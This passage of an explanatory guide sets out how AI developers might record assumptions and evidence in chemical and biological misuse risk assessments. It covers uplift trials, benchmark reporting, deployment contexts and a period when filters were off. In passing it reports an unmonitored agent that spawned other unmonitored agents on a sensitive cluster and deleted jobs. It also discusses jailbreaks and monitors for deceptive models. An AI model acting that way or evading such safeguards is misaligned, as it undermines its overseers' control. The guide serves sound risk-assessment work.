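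Thezvi objects that the evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize. More testing of the same kind would not remove this doubt. Assessors should note in the record any assumption whose failure would also make the evidence for it unreliable.

### Do the tests resemble the real task, and who is the attacker?

In February, Anthropic gave three reasons why it found it hard to infer from strong test scores how much real help an attacker would get over a project lasting months. It was unsure about attackers' characteristics and skills, experts disagreed about the importance of hands-on skill, and the tests used proxies for the dangerous tasks. Anyone who draws a conclusion from the scores has to make an assumption about each.

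For the proxy, assessors can record what the test leaves out and how the omission probably affects the result. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its written planning trials left out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. These omissions probably bias the results in different directions. A written plan may overstate what a novice could do in a laboratory, but a volunteer with two days may give up sooner than a determined attacker.

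Developers describe the attacker in very different ways. Zhang extracted the descriptions from twelve developers' safety policies as of April 2026. The table shows how six of these developers describe the less capable attackers they consider for chemical and biological misuse.

| Developer | Knowledge or skill | Group or resources | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not a subject-matter expert | Not stated | Not stated |
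| Anthropic | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Individuals and relatively small teams | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Low to medium resources | Not stated |
| Meta | Low or moderate skill | Small cells | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Medium skill, such as a science or engineering education | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Basic relevant technical background | Not stated | Not stated |

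An evaluator recruiting volunteers to represent the attacker in Google DeepMind's policy would know roughly what budget to give them but not what they should have studied. Microsoft's policy indicates what the attacker has studied but not the budget. The developer Magic's policy is more specific, though only for cyberattacks. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly commit to an analysis plan before they run a trial, which makes it harder to choose a convenient interpretation afterwards.

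The people who misuse a model may not match an assessment's description of them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes cases of biological misuse, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the people involved as scientific researchers. WDBO describes their work more cautiously than the Examiner, as research that could have led to biological weapons. Even by WDBO's account, an assessment that considers only novices may overlook relevant users.

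### How much does hands-on skill matter?

Much laboratory skill is *tacit knowledge*, or know-how that is hard to put into words, such as how to tell from a subtle visual cue when a reaction is ready. Experts disagree about how often novices fail because they lack it, and therefore about how much a model's advice could help them.

The experts also disagree about whether a model can teach some of this skill. Anthropic thinks a sufficiently advanced model might, because, unlike a website, it can answer questions while someone is working. A sceptic could reply that a beginner often doesn't know what to ask or can't describe what has gone wrong.

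Anthropic's small laboratory pilot is hard to interpret because everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many suggest. But when people succeed without the model, it has little room to improve their results, so the pilot provided little evidence about uplift. Harder procedures might have led to different conclusions about both tacit knowledge and uplift.

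A record should therefore list as separate assumptions how often novices fail for lack of hands-on skill and how much of that skill the model can supply. In a laboratory trial, the internet-only group's results are evidence of how often novices fail, and the comparison between groups is evidence of what the model adds. Anthropic co-sponsored a larger laboratory study with this design after the pilot.

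### How long would an attacker need help?

Anthropic's February case for its safeguards depended heavily on an assumption about time. The company expected making a biological weapon to take months, and thought a non-expert would probably need dozens of answers from the model over weeks, if not months. It therefore worried most about *jailbreaks* (methods of getting a model past its safeguards) that work across many dangerous questions without making the answers worse. An attacker whose jailbreak worked only briefly would struggle to get useful guidance for the whole project.

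Anthropic admitted that it had no confident view on whether a non-expert could obtain a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. If so, it argued, the safeguards would still reduce the risk, because its filters also aim to block brief requests and many jailbreaks seem to degrade the model's answers. But it would be less confident in the reduction.

Another estimate in the report supports a low risk rating only if this assumption about time is right. Anthropic had earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. An attacker who needed help for months would face long interruptions, but one who needed a single session could wait for a jailbreak to become available. The prediction may have been too pessimistic, since by February Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak in more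 than six months. However, it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that outside testers had reported privately.

The company's planning trial offers some evidence about brief help, since participants had only two days. Claude improved their plans, but every participant still made critical errors. The trial doesn't show whether a few more weeks would have removed those errors.

None of the developer descriptions Zhang collected say how long an attacker seeking chemical or biological weapons would have. Anthropic's policy doesn't either, but its risk report states the assumption and discusses what would follow if it were wrong.

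### What is the comparison?

Anthropic chose the internet as the baseline for its planning trials because it was the easiest alternative to access. But free AI models are now easy to access too, and adding them to the baseline can change the result.

In Model M's fictional trial, 35% of the novices with the model succeeded, 10 percentage points more than in the baseline group, which had internet search and free AI models. Suppose the team then gives another 60 novices internet search alone, and 7 of them succeed, or about 12%. Compared with this group, Model M's uplift is 23 points. The team's threshold is 15 points, so whether the estimate crosses it depends on the choice of baseline.

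The same choice affects the overall risk rating. Anthropic reports both the marginal risk that its own models add and an *industry-wide* or "absolute" risk, which is the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models with equal safeguards, and together these models double the number of people who could make a weapon. If one developer withdrew its model, attackers would use one of the other four, so each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero despite this doubling.

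In February Anthropic applied its "very low but not negligible" rating to both kinds of risk. Its argument was mostly about its own models and safeguards, so it did not depend on rival models being dangerous. Still, the industry-wide rating is hypothetical. If other developers have weaker safeguards, the industry's actual risk will be higher than the rating.

A developer whose rating depends on rivals' models should record which models it used for comparison, when, and what safeguards they had. If a rival withdraws its model or improves its filters, the developer's marginal risk can rise without any change to its own model. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Reporting both kinds of risk, as Anthropic did again in August, at least shows readers whether a reassuring rating depends on what other companies have already released.

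### An entry in the register

A list of assumptions is most useful as a *register* in which every entry has the same fields. Here is an example entry for a fictional model, Model M.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A person with a basic technical background would need help from Model M over at least four weeks to complete a weapons project. |
| Basis | Three outside biologists agreed that such a project would take months. No trial has varied how long novices could use a model. |
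| Confidence | Low |
| Effect on the conclusion if false | The capability judgement stays the same. The risk rating for the public service rises from "low" to "moderate", because the team expects the filters to interrupt repeated requests but not to stop every single one. |
| Warning sign | In a new trial, novices with one day of access score at least 80% as well as novices with four weeks. |
| Owner | Head of threat modelling |
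| Review date | 1 September, or earlier if the filters change |

The claim specifies four weeks because "sustained help" is too vague for any evidence to clearly contradict. The basis shows that the figure comes from expert judgement about how long the project takes, which is not quite the same as how long someone needs help.

To fill in the effect field, the team has to decide what it would conclude if the assumption failed. Anthropic said it would have less confidence in its safeguards if brief help were enough, but it didn't say whether it would change the rating. Thezvi complains that the August report sometimes concedes an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. An effect field would make that harder.

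Dewar and colleagues want warning signs to be unambiguous. In February Anthropic promised to consider significant changes in how long an attacker would need the model, but it set no threshold for "significant". Some assumptions have no reliable warning sign. When Anthropic's contractors found no jailbreaks in private online spaces, the company acknowledged that there might be none, or that the contractors might have failed to get into the right ones. If the absence of warning signs would not be reassuring, the entry should include that caveat.

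The owner is responsible for watching the sign and bringing the entry up for review. The review date limits how long the team can rely on the assumption without checking it. Dewar and colleagues point out that almost any assumption could fail eventually, so planners need a time limit before they can say which ones are vulnerable.

### When the list gets too long

A careful team can easily list so many assumptions that nobody reads the register and the few decisive ones are missed. Dewar and colleagues set no limit, although they consider 2,000 clearly too many. To shorten a list, they suggest raising the standard for importance and removing the assumptions whose failure would change least. They advise planners to do this only in extreme cases. Preferably, planners would first check which assumptions could fail within the time limit, since that check shortens the list anyway. Any cut also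 needs the agreement of the organisation's leaders, because it removes options they might have wanted to consider.

The first page of a CB assessment can list the assumptions whose failure would change the risk rating or the release decision, starting with those most likely to fail before the review date. Assumptions whose failure would change only the confidence level can follow, and the rest can go in an appendix. This ordering doesn't require the team to score effect and vulnerability, so they won't be tempted to multiply the scores.

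Checking assumptions one at a time can miss some that matter. Suppose the team rates the risk from Model M's public service as low because it assumes that novices lack hands-on skill and that the filters work. If only one assumption failed, the other might still justify "low", so neither would appear to matter. But if both failed, the rating would be wrong. The team should also ask what would happen if assumptions that back each other up failed together.

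Ranking also fails if the team misjudges an assumption. In a footnote to its February report, Anthropic said its filters might sometimes be down but that it expected this to be rare. According to The Next Web, the company had run 133 million contractor chats with its biological filters off between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic later revised its February rating for known weapons for the worse, a change that ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The assessment depended on the filters running everywhere they should have been, so that assumption belonged on the first page.

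No ranking can include an assumption that nobody thought of. Thezvi makes a similar criticism of the eight routes to disaster in Anthropic's misalignment section. If a company prepares for the eight dangers it has listed, its success against them is weak evidence about dangers missing from the list. As a modest remedy, Dewar suggests giving the register to someone from outside the team, under the heading "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", and seeing what that person adds.

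## What should the record say about each piece of evidence?

After listing the assumptions, an assessor still has to describe the evidence that relies on them, and a score alone doesn't describe it well. A model's score of 60% on a biology test could be alarming or reassuring, depending on how difficult the questions were, how well experts did on them, which version of the model was tested and how hard the testers tried to get its best performance.

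### Reporting a benchmark

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on it during drafting.

| Group | What the developer should report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
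| Threat relevance | The ability tested, the misuse scenario it concerns, an example question, and any score that would settle whether the model has the ability | A high score matters only if the ability would help an attacker |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, who or what marked the answers, and how far markers agreed | Models can guess multiple-choice answers, and answer keys contain errors |
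| Elicitation | The exact version, the safeguards running, the prompts, tools and computing limits | The same model can score very differently under different conditions |
| Model performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | A gap between two models may be chance |
| Baseline | How people did on the test, who they were, and what time and resources they had | Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether 60% is good |
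| Interpretation | The conclusion, how each test contributed, what would have changed it, the time allowed for review, and any disagreement | A reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the results |

A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for giving more detail. For uncertainty, for example, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval, and a full point also requires the number of runs.

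Two tests in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 show why these details can matter. On a set of unusual biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 out of 1, but it reached 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. Because the card gives both scores and this reason, readers can judge that choice for themselves. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, well short of the 27 that Anthropic would have found concerning. Anthropic considered the human marking unreliable, so this apparently reassuring result deserves little weight.

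Before testing, a team can decide which result would be enough to conclude that a capability is absent (a *rule-out result*) and which would be enough to conclude that it is present (a *rule-in result*). The same test rarely provides both. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model that scores below the novice average of 60% on an easy multiple-choice test almost certainly lacks expert laboratory skill. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because real laboratory work is harder than the test. Developers should also report whether they chose these thresholds before or after seeing the scores.

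STREAM assesses how well a model report describes a test, not how good the test is. A developer who describes a badly designed quiz fully and candidly can earn full marks, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They count only what appears in the model report, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that readers would have to look up elsewhere. Many of the criteria also apply to red-teaming and uplift trials, but the standard is not sufficient for them.

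### What three developers reported

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, but all three came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately. All three researchers then settled disagreements and sent their grades to the companies for comment. The process still left room for judgement, and all three graders had helped write the standard.

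At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude 4 report's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19.

Taken together, the reports did better. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. In particular, no report included an example question, gave full details of elicitation or specified a result that would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

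All three developers used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers problems that arise in laboratory work. Anthropic and OpenAI gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its scores but compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the other three.

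NTI, a security non-profit, and Concordia AI have since convened a working group to agree on a minimum standard for reporting biological tests. One of their concerns is that readers may attribute a difference in scores to the models when it came from how each organisation ran the test.

### One line of a table, unpacked

Anthropic's February risk report summarizes its planning trial in one row of a table. People with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13% for their plans, while the control group, which had only the internet, averaged 25%. Anthropic gives the uplift as 2.53×, the ratio of the two averages, beside a threshold of 2.8×.

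The ± range for Opus 4 runs from 50% to 76%. Dividing both ends by 25% gives an uplift of about 2.0× to 3.0×, which includes the threshold. This range is arithmetic on the published figures and does not come from Anthropic. It is too narrow because it treats the control average as exact. In the 2025 system card, Anthropic gave the control group's score as 25% ± 13%, a margin that the February table omits. For the same 63% score, the uplift would be 1.7× if the control group's true average were 38% and about 5.3× if it were 12%.

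Each group had only 8 to 10 people, and Anthropic's account of the trial does not define "±". The symbol has three common meanings, which imply different ranges for a group of nine. The calculations below again treat the control average as exact.

| If ± 13 is | 95% range for the Opus 4 average | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% confidence interval | 50% to 76% | 2.0× to 3.0× |
| The standard deviation of individual scores | About 53% to 73% | 2.1× to 2.9× |
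| The standard error of the average | About 33% to 93% | 1.3× to 3.7× |

The threshold of 2.8× lies inside all three ranges, so the trial could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below it. Readers would not have had to work this out themselves if the system card had included one more clause.

The February table also simplifies the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if uplift was no more than 2.8× and significantly higher if uplift reached 5×. Opus 4's 2.53× was below the first limit, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to rule the capability out. This was sensible given the size of the trial. Someone who reads only the February table can't tell why a model that scored below the threshold has stronger protections.

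A trial may also be unable to reach the upper limit. If the control group averages 25%, even perfect plans from everyone else give an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two averages, the trial could have produced at most 0.75. It could therefore have cleared a model but not reached either upper limit, even though Anthropic describes human uplift trials as its typical way of ruling a capability in. A team can avoid this by working out beforehand, from a pilot or a guess at the control score, which results are possible.

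### Evidence borrowed from another model

The planning result in the Claude Opus 4.6 column comes from Opus 4. Anthropic reserves these expensive trials for models less capable than its best, where the result might decide which protections to apply. Opus 4.6 was going to get the stronger protections anyway. This is a reasonable use of a testing budget, but the old result is only indirect evidence of how much Opus 4.6 would help an attacker.

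This kind of borrowing is hard to avoid because human trials are scarce. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human trial for only one of seven developers, and it was this same planning trial.

Anthropic's table labels the results it borrows from other models, which it does for two reasons. Nobody had tested Opus 4.6 in the planning trial or the expert red-teaming, so those figures come from an older model and probably understate what Opus 4.6 can do. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 on one long virology task but reported Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.89 because it was higher. That figure overstates Opus 4.6's own score and so errs on the side of caution. Readers need to know why a result was borrowed to tell in which direction to adjust it.

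Even a labelled result can mislead. In the column for Claude Sonnet 4, the February table gives a VCT score from Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a note that this score was higher than Claude Opus 4's. But according to the 2025 system card, Sonnet 3.7 scored lower than Opus 4 and higher than Sonnet 4, so the note presumably should have named Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4.

Versions of a single model also differ. For the trial of Sonnet 4, Anthropic used an early version that was probably less capable than the final one. Testers often choose a version with its safeguards removed because they expect it to show more of what the model can do, but on one of the virology tasks the finished Claude 4 models scored higher than the versions without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers who did not test the released version to estimate how its capabilities differ.

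An entry for borrowed evidence should name the model and version that produced the result, and explain why the result was used, the likely direction of the error, and the reason for expecting that direction. A later assessor can check an argument such as "Opus 4.6 scores higher than Opus 4 on the automated biology tests, so people would probably plan at least as well with it." The figure should keep its label wherever it appears, including on a summary slide.

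### A trial that found no significant difference

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to a METR (2026) post by one of the researchers, nobody knew whether that skill would help a novice in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks that summer, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks modelling the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

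The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no instruction in the laboratory techniques. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

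Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of three core tasks as the main outcome. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it even if the models had no effect.

But chance could also have hidden a real effect. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a cut of about three quarters in novices' success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Given five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level under the same test. (This calculation uses the published counts and is not in the paper.) Ten successes would have meant that people with models did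 about twice as well, but the difference would still not have been significant.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model that combined results from all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated an uplift of about 1.4× on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 86% probability that the AI models helped at all. The upper limit matches the main result's only by coincidence. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so a record should label it as exploratory and list it separately from the outcome they had chosen in advance.

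Other results suggest that the models gave some help. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference became significant (80% against 63%) when the researchers left out the 25 people who had missed too many sessions. That second comparison covers only people who kept going, and leaving out the others can distort it if access to a model affected who stayed. A record that includes the significant result should also include the result for all participants.

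An assessor could fairly write: "This trial did not detect an effect on completion of the core tasks. For novices using models from mid-2025, the results are compatible with a modest benefit but make an uplift above about 2.6× on a typical task unlikely." Shortening this to "novices got no uplift in the laboratory" would present the failure to detect an effect as evidence that there was none.

The date matters because some of the obstacles came from the models' mistakes. For one of the core tasks, models often proposed incorrect genetic sequences and materials. As a result, people with models were no more likely to request the right materials, though they submitted their first requests sooner. Newer models may make fewer such errors. Users may also improve with practice, although people with models considered them less useful in the eighth week than in the second. Both groups rated YouTube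 as their most helpful resource, so better text answers might not remove an obstacle that people overcome by watching someone do the task.

Hands-on skill may explain part of the gap between the 1.4× from this trial and the 2.53× from Anthropic's planning trial, but the trials also differed in their models, participants and length. The planning figure is a ratio of average marks, whereas the laboratory figure is a ratio of success rates. Someone who gets half the steps right earns about half marks for a plan but usually produces nothing in the laboratory.

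*Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes newer evidence from a virology uplift trial. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. People with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. An assessor should check these second-hand figures against the system card before using them. If they are correct, the assessor has a direct result for Opus 4.6 and no longer needs to rely entirely on results for Opus 4.

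An evidence entry should give the uplift and leave the step from uplift to risk to a separate entry with its own reasons, because even a large uplift in a laboratory would not translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak with a 5× uplift, if a repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues found one.

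### Tests that can no longer clear a model

A test can provide evidence that a model is harmless only while some harmless models still fail it. Suppose 95% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones would pass an easy biology test. A harmless model is then ten times as likely to fail as a dangerous one (50% against 5%), so a failure is good evidence that a model is harmless. A pass is only weak evidence of danger, because dangerous models are less than twice as likely to pass as harmless ones.

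Now suppose that general progress raises the pass rate of harmless models to 94%. Few models would fail, so the test could rarely clear one. Dangerous models would also fail almost as often (5%) as harmless ones (6%). If a strong new model did fail, the team should first suspect that it had not elicited the model's full ability.

Researchers call such tests *saturated*, but the word can mean either that models score above experts or that they approach a perfect score. A record should specify which sense it is using. Anthropic used the first sense in 2025 when it called the VCT saturated, because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had exceeded the expert average of 22.1%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses the second sense. It finds that most public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk have rapidly saturated, but it makes an exception for the VCT. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on the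 VCT, so the test can still show which of two models is better, although it can no longer show that either falls below expert level. Anthropic now reports it only to measure the trend.

A test's format can also hide progress. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the VCT with one correct answer per question. When the test's designers required models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. A team that relied on that format could have concluded that the new model was no more capable than the one it had already cleared.

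A rule-out test that works for one model may not work for the next. For LAB-Bench, a set of questions on laboratory research, Anthropic set the limit at human-level performance on all four of the tasks it used. Opus 4 reached that level on three of them, and Opus 4.6 exceeded it on all four. A record should therefore state when the team last judged that a test could still clear a model.

Some tests have a middle range of scores that neither rules a capability in nor rules it out. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic's 2025 rule was that a score below 50% ruled the capability out, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so these tasks did not rule the capability out. Anthropic also relied on other evidence, including expert red-teaming, when it decided to keep Sonnet 4 under the lighter protections. The February table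 gives only the 80% limit, which makes Sonnet 4's 63.5% look as if it ruled the capability out.

### An evidence entry for Model M

Here is an example entry in which all details and numbers are invented. The team assessing Model M has its own written trial, described earlier, but its only laboratory evidence comes from an older model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | In a six-week trial, 9 of 45 novices with Model L completed a set of harmless laboratory tasks, compared with 6 of 45 novices who had only the baseline resources. |
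| Model tested | BORROWED. Model L, the predecessor of Model M, in its released version with safeguards off. Nobody has run this trial with Model M. |
| Reason for borrowing | A new trial would take five months, and the release decision is due on 1 June. |
| Conditions | Random assignment; four hours of practice with the model; markers unaware of the groups. The baseline was internet search plus the AI models that were free on 1 January 2025. |
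| Result | 7 percentage points more success with Model L (95% interval −9 to 22) |
| Limits set in advance | Significant uplift ruled out if the whole interval lies below 15 points, and ruled in if it all lies above 15. Neither applies. |
| Probable error | Novices would probably do better with Model M than with Model L. Free AI models have also improved, so the baseline group would probably do better too. Direction of the net error unknown. |
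| Supports | Model L was unlikely to raise novices' success on these tasks by more than about 22 points. |
| Does not support | Any claim that Model M gives no significant uplift, or any claim about people with laboratory training |
| Shared with other evidence | The firm that marked this trial also marked the written trial of Model M. |

The "probable error" field keeps the team from assuming that a result from a weaker model sets a minimum for the uplift from a stronger one. Novices would probably do at least as well with the stronger model, but uplift is measured against a baseline, and the team's current baseline includes free models from a year later. If those models improved faster than the developer's own, Model M could give less uplift than Model L did.

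The written trial found a difference of 10 points and the laboratory trial found 7. The team should record these results in separate entries, not average them into "8.5 points of uplift", because the trials measured different tasks with different models.

The last field is needed because two results that look separate may share a weakness. In Anthropic's February table, the consulting firm Deloitte marked the planning trial, supplied the expert red-teamers and helped develop the long virology tasks. If Deloitte's specialists had misjudged which steps of the process are hardest, all three results could be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would be less reassuring than it looks.

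## How should differences between deployment contexts be recorded?

One capability judgement covers both groups of Model M's users, but each group may need its own risk judgement because different safeguards apply. Suppose a member of the public and a contractor ask the model the same harmful question. The member of the public uses the public service, where a filter blocks the question and alerts a reviewer. The contractor uses an internal platform without the filter, so the model may answer without anyone finding out. A single risk rating could not describe both the public service and the internal platform.

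Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, divides its risk analysis into the deployment environment, the threat source (whoever or whatever could cause the harm) and the capability needed to cause it. A team using this split can assess the environment and likely users for each context, but it has to test capability again if a context changes what the model can do. Specialist software might let a model finish a task that it could only describe in a chat window, and a variant trained to refuse less may answer questions that the standard version refuses. In its February risk report, Anthropic separately assessed the alignment of a Claude Opus 4.6 variant with reduced refusals and of Claude Gov, a government version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

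### An inventory of contexts

The team first needs a list of every way anyone can access the model. Nine contexts cover most cases, and one user may belong to several.

| Context | How it may differ | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Anyone can sign up | Expected users, identity checks, filters on each product |
| Cloud resellers | Another company runs the service and may hold the logs | Who runs the filters, who reads the alerts, who can cut off a customer |
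| Users exempted from filters | Vetting replaces some automatic blocking | What the vetters check, which filters remain, when the exemption expires |
| Government networks | The developer may not see the traffic | Which variant runs there, and who watches for misuse |
| Internal use | Staff may get a model first, with fewer restrictions | Which staff, which safeguards, which tests came beforehand |
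| Contractors | Outside firms may hire and screen the users | The firms' screening standards, and whether the filters run |
| Agents with biological tools | The model can act through software or equipment | Each tool, any human approval, logs of what the tool did |
| Other languages | Developers may have tested the filters mainly in English | Results for each language tested, and a list of untested ones |
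| Downloadable weights | Users run the model on their own computers | The date of release, and how long the judgement should hold |

Developers often know least about contexts that other organisations run. In February Anthropic expected major governments and technology companies to use Opus 4.6, but it knew less about their use than about its own. If a developer cannot see the traffic in a context, it should have less confidence in that context's row, even if the customer seems trustworthy.

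Exemptions exist because some legitimate research resembles dangerous work. Anthropic's explanation of its biology safeguards mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The February report listed manual vetting of exempted users among the company's stronger protections. Vetting then provides much of the protection that a filter provides elsewhere, so a record should describe it in as much detail, including how many applicants the vetters reject and whether an exemption covers one person or a whole institution. An applicant's stated purpose is weak evidence, because sophisticated actors can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A scientific career isn't proof of good intentions either, because press accounts of Anthropic's September misuse cases described the people involved as researchers.

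A developer's staff may make heavy use of a model that the public can't use. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it does with its other leading models. It had no plans to release a newer model, known only as Model 2, outside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2. Thezvi describes the review before internal use as much shorter and based mostly on discussions among key staff, who drew largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. As a precaution, Anthropic first deployed Model 2 only in places with better controls. The internal row in a record may therefore be based on weaker evidence than the public row, even though staff have the stronger model.

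A record that describes a deployment as "monitored" should also give the share of traffic that the developer stores, the share that it reviews, and what the reviewers look for. By thezvi's account, one of Anthropic's internal monitors checks a quarter of the potentially consequential traffic from its most common coding agents. Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from this kind of monitoring, although it logs most of that use. These monitors look for models that deceive people or sabotage their work, and thezvi's list of targets does not include employees seeking help with a weapon.

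### Agents and downloadable weights

An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions through other software. If it can use biological design software or automated laboratory equipment, it might perform steps that a chat user would have to do alone. A novice's lack of hands-on skill could then matter less, so an uplift result from a chat trial may not apply to an agent. A filter that inspects only the conversation would also miss whatever passes between the model and its tools.

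The team needs to verify what an agent can reach, because the actual setup may differ from the intended one. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and thezvi complains that the company noticed only during a later review. In another case, an employee whose use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents. The new agents also ran unmonitored, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff noticed after the agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident. Neither case concerned biology, but a context table that listed only the intended tools and logs would have been wrong in both.

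Anyone who downloads a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's involvement. The developer can't read these users' logs, make them keep a filter, or recall the copies if a danger appears later. A company that runs its own service can add safeguards if its rating turns out to be too optimistic, but a company that publishes weights has to make a judgement that will still hold when people have modified the model and connected it to tools that don't exist yet. The record should therefore explain which modifications the team tested and how far ahead it tried to look.

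Theft can put a closed model in the same position. thezvi points out that Anthropic's August precautions against theft did not cover theft by nation states. Any rating that assumes the weights are secure should state that limit beside it.

### The platforms missing from the February report

Anthropic meant its February report to cover all of the company's activities, but the report missed a large group of contractors, hired through outside firms, who use Anthropic's human feedback platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. In May 2025 the company first deployed models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through these platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of the August report.

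The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off blocking and stopped alerts from being recorded, so nothing prompted a reviewer to look. Anyone who wanted to find misuse later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

Screening of the contractors did not make up for the missing filters. Anthropic left the screening to the outside firms, and conceded that many of those firms could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", the less capable of the two kinds of attacker it considers. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the firms before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer. The February report had counted manual vetting of exempted users as a protection, but these contractors were in effect exempt without that vetting.

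After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent on the platforms for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful applications. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

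The search covered all the human messages, not just a sample, but it was weakest for the red-teaming group. Red-teamers ask harmful questions as part of their job, so an attacker hired as one could have left transcripts that looked like ordinary work. Staff read only 30 of the group's transcripts. If they drew these at random from the 378 that were flagged, and 30 of the 378 were concerning, they had about an 8% chance of missing every concerning one. They might also have mistaken a concerning transcript for a normal test.

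Reading flagged transcripts can't show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 failed to flag. A team could estimate this by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, or by adding known harmful ones and counting how many Sonnet 5 flags.

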